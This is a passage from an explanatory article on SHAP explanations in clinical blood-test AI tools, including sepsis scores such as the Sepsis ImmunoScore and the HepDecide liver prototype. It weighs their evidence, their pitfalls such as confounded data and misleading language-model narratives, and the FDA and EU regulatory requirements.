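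The order of information might encourage this. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people in the skin study relied on the AI more if they saw explanations before forming their own view. A blood-test tool could have the doctor record a provisional diagnosis before it shows the score and the chart. This would also give researchers the before-and-after decisions that the Pavia study lacked.

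Researchers can test whether doctors use the content of an explanation chart by giving some of them a false one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test. Clinicians chose an insulin dose unaided, then with the AI's recommended dose, and then with an explanation in which the researchers had shuffled the contributions among the inputs. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations were medically plausible, and the clinicians didn't know the explanations were false. A sepsis version of the test could keep the score the same but assign CRP's contribution to sodium. If doctors followed the advice just as often with the false chart as with the real one, they would be responding to the presence of a chart rather than to the markers on it.

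## Tools in use and what regulators ask them to show

Clinicians can already use tools that apply these methods to a patient's blood results. The tools range from a free website to a device authorised for sale, and some do not show the clinician an explanation.

| Tool | Status | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| SBC-SHAP | Free research website | Sepsis risk from 0 to 100%, with red and blue SHAP bars |
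| Sepsis system at Tri-Service General Hospital, Taipei | Running on the hospital's internal server | Estimated probability of sepsis |
| Sepsis ImmunoScore | Authorised for sale in the US since April 2024 | Score, risk category and the inputs that raised or lowered the score |
| HepDecide | Prototype, not yet used with live patients | Liver-disease scores, five flagged markers and a written report |

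### Two tools built on blood counts

SBC-SHAP grew out of work on the Leipzig sepsis data. The clinician enters the patient's age, sex and the five blood-count values, with the time of each measurement. Walke told JALM Talk that the tool also uses the patient's earlier counts and a reference point built from patients without sepsis. The reference point helped raise sensitivity from about 78% to more than 82%, at a specificity of 80%. Most of the Leipzig sepsis cases had only one count, so they had no trend to analyse.

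According to Walke, a predicted risk near 100% means that the patient most probably has sepsis. That is doubtful on an ordinary ward, where sepsis is rare. If the tool performed equally well on the newer Leipzig records, it would correctly flag about 400 sepsis cases and wrongly flag about 73,000 other blood counts, so about one flag in 180 would be correct. Flags with scores near 100% should be correct more often, but measuring how often would require comparing predicted risks with actual ones. Walke mentioned a survey of clinicians only as a possible next step.

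The Taipei system already runs inside a hospital. In *AI-Driven Innovations for Early Sepsis Detection*, Lin, Chung and colleagues (2025) describe how a doctor logs in, enters a record number, selects the blood-count values and receives a probability of sepsis from a boosted-tree model. The SHAP plot in the paper's appendix ranks lymphocyte percentage first, with low values raising the predicted risk.

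This looks medically sound, but it may largely reflect how the team chose the patients. All 654 patients with sepsis were in intensive care. Of the 838 without sepsis, 746 were outpatients at routine appointments, and only 92 were intensive-care patients in whom tests had found no pathogen. The averages differ mainly between intensive care and the outpatient clinic:

| Average value | Intensive care, sepsis | Intensive care, no pathogen found | Outpatients |
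|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphocytes (% of white cells) | 13.4 | 9.3 | 29.1 |
| Neutrophils (% of white cells) | 78.5 | 84.6 | 60.9 |
| White cells (thousand per microlitre) | 10.1 | 11.3 | 6.9 |

Among intensive care patients, low lymphocyte counts were evidence against sepsis. A model given only whether a patient was in intensive care would have an AUROC of about 0.945 on the whole dataset, while the hospital's model reached 0.90 on its test patients. The 0.90 therefore gives an intensive care doctor little assurance that the hospital's model can tell sepsis from other critical illness.

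### The ImmunoScore's result screen

The Sepsis ImmunoScore was the first AI tool for sepsis authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues (2024) report that they developed it on 2,366 patients and tested it on 698 from other hospitals, where its AUROC was 0.81. A doctor orders it once, like a laboratory test, for an adult with suspected sepsis who is already having a blood culture. A random forest combines up to 22 inputs: age, six vital signs and 15 blood values. Twelve of the inputs are compulsory, including CRP and procalcitonin. Every patient with a score therefore has both results, so simply having either one can't serve as a warning sign in the model.

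FDA's decision summary, hosted by the consultancy Innolitics, includes an example of the result screen. The patient scores 92, in the "very high" category. Under the heading "Parameters Increasing Risk of Sepsis", the screen lists a breathing rate of 63, a systolic blood pressure of 77, a procalcitonin of 5.47 ng/mL and four other values. A second list contains the inputs that lowered the score, and a third shows that albumin was unavailable. The software fills in a missing albumin with an estimate, and the third list lets the doctor see that it wasn't measured.

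A white cell count of 11.5 thousand lowered the score, although it is slightly above the usual reference interval. This is probably because the software compares the patient with the development group, all of whom had a suspected infection and about a third of whom had sepsis. White cells ranked last of the 22 inputs in the validation data but first in the Leipzig model. Both rankings can be right, since the ImmunoScore also receives procalcitonin and CRP.

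FDA's summary includes a caveat that the bars explain only how the software calculated the score. They don't indicate a marker's biological significance or how much weight a clinician should give it. The on-screen heading reads like a statement about the patient, and "Inputs that raised the score" would fit the caveat better.

The contributions add up to the score, which isn't a probability. Among validation patients who scored between 67 and 87, 42% had sepsis, so ten points on a bar don't correspond to ten percentage points of risk.

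The ranking is also partly circular. The label was the 2016 definition of sepsis, and the developers chose some inputs because they are part of that definition. Platelets and bilirubin, which are both in the definition, ranked third and sixth in the validation data, but those ranks are little help in judging whether the model learned anything beyond it.

The developers tested whether the bars were stable by making 200 copies of each validation patient's data, adding random errors of the size that laboratories and bedside devices normally make, and recalculating the contributions. Agreement between copies, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was above 0.90 for the ten most important inputs and above 0.75 for all the others except temperature. According to the decision summary, the contributions are reproducible and correct. The test shows only that they are reproducible, because a wrong contribution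 can be just as stable as a right one. The software estimates each SHAP value by random sampling, with 100 rounds and a fixed starting seed. The fixed seed gives the same patient identical bars each time, but it doesn't remove the sampling error.

A usability study tested 15 nurses, five doctors, five physician assistants and five nurse practitioners. After training, they answered questions about a still image of the result screen over a video call, with the user manual available. Everyone scored above the 90% pass mark. Two of the nine topics were whether participants understood the SHAP values and whether they found them useful. The results are evidence that trained staff can read the screen, but they don't show whether the SHAP values improve decisions, and the summary describes no comparison of clinicians working with and without the tool.

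### Reasons written by a language model

*HepDecide* (Tokatlı, 2026) describes a prototype meant to help non-specialists decide which patients with abnormal liver tests to refer. It has separate models for inflamed fatty liver, cirrhosis (advanced scarring) and survival with liver cancer. For each prediction, the software picks the five markers with the largest SHAP contributions and flags each as above, within or below its reference range. A language model then writes a report using these flagged markers, the risk scores, the patient's results and passages retrieved from guidelines and other reference documents.

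The flags supply the normal ranges that the German heart specialists found missing from their SHAP chart. But the top five markers accounted for only 58 to 73% of the total attribution across the three models, so a report limited to them leaves out more than a quarter of what moved the score.

A written report can also give the wrong reason for a marker's effect on a prediction. A bar labelled "albumin 2.8: raises risk" gives no reason, but a language model asked for a clinical narrative will tend to add one. The hypothetical infection model, for example, used low albumin to recognise patients on a high-dependency ward. A language model could write that low albumin suggests inflammation and may be an early sign of infection. It would have reported the albumin value and its contribution to the score correctly, and the medical statement would be true in general, but the infection model would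 have raised the score for a different reason. Retrieving guidelines doesn't solve this, because a guideline describes the disease, not how one hospital's records arose.

A wrong label on a score can cause a similar error. HepDecide's liver-cancer model was trained on data from 165 patients, all with liver cancer, to predict one-year survival. In one of Tokatlı's examples, the prototype gives a liver-cancer score of 16.9% to an obese man with otherwise normal blood results. Tokatlı warns that this isn't his chance of having cancer, but a language model that receives the number labelled "liver cancer" could easily describe it that way.

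A well-written explanation can also hide a weak prediction. When Tokatlı re-evaluated the models with stricter separation of training and test patients, their AUROC was 0.67 for inflamed fatty liver and 0.81 for cirrhosis. FIB-4, a standard formula that uses age, platelets and two liver enzymes, reached 0.92 for cirrhosis on the same patients. Only five of them had cirrhosis, so FIB-4's higher score could easily be due to chance.

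Tokatlı doesn't report testing whether the written reasons match the models' behaviour. Three liver specialists had rated reports during development, but the project didn't keep the records, and Tokatlı withdrew the results. Kamalov's dementia experiment tested only for a related failure, in which reports don't mention missing tests. A direct test would be to plant a known artefact in the training data, as Adebayo and colleagues did with X-rays, and count how many reports attribute its effect to the disease.

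### What US and EU rules require

FDA (2024) created a new class of device for software that helps to predict or diagnose sepsis when it authorised the ImmunoScore. 510k Database's *FDA Product Code SAK* lists a second company in that class, Bayesian Health. Makers must test the software on representative patients, provide the information needed to interpret its output, show that the intended users can interpret it, and monitor the software's performance after sale. FDA's order lists overreliance as a risk but doesn't mention SHAP, so a maker could presumably comply by providing a well-documented score without a chart of each marker's contribution.

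A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted this as calling for a plain-language description of the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the validation results. The Dutch clinicians asked for similar information without being prompted, and a contribution chart provides little of it.

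A chart wouldn't have exempted a sepsis score from regulation under FDA's 2022 guidance. According to MedTech Dive, the agency clarified that software giving a risk score or probability for a condition should count as a device. A lawyer it quoted said that part of the agency's argument was concern about automation bias. FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, so developers can't assume that the 2022 position on risk scores still holds. The condition about independent review remains because it comes from the law, which doesn't require SHAP or any other particular method.

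The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by an outside body. Providers must make such a system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, include information that helps explain the output. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the result. The articles that set these transparency and oversight requirements don't mention SHAP.

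These duties don't yet bind makers of blood-test devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies them to medical devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that to as late as August 2028.

Scholars disagree on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. Opponents of a requirement point out that doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, as long as trials show that they work. Defenders reply that a drug's effect usually carries over to other hospitals, while a model's accuracy may not, even within the same city. The Wuhan tree supports the defenders' point about accuracy, but it was fully readable, so it is a better argument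 for local validation than for explanations.

### Evidence from real use

A tool's accuracy can change once hospitals adopt it. MedTech Dive cites a Michigan Medicine study in which a sepsis tool from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, performed worse than advertised. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (2026) reports that the ImmunoScore predicted these outcomes more accurately than the clinical scores in 6,027 adults with suspected infection. This comparison of accuracy can't show whether patients do better when their doctors see the score, or whether the SHAP bars make any difference.

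Even less is known about the other tools in use. Lin and colleagues held workshops and gathered feedback from staff, but gave no figures on how often doctors follow the Taipei system's result or what happens to patients. Walke gave no such figures for SBC-SHAP. No clinician has used HepDecide in a real consultation.

Prenosis, which makes the ImmunoScore, has to keep checking the tool's accuracy. According to the decision summary, Prenosis will collect scores and outcomes for a random subset of patients at some hospitals, and analyse them yearly or once it has at least 750 orders. It will also compare incoming data, including which inputs are available, with data from a reference period. If the data have drifted, Prenosis will notify users, take the tool out of clinical use and look for the cause. This comparison should detect a change in which tests a hospital orders, like the hypothetical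 lactate dehydrogenase panel.

The published outline doesn't include tracking SHAP contributions, although this could help staff see which data changes affect the scores. If a new analyser reads platelets 10% lower, for instance, the platelet contributions would shift across all patients. But contributions depend only on the model and its inputs. If better treatment makes a high urea less dangerous, the model will keep assigning it the same contribution, and only data on patients' outcomes can show that the risk has fallen.
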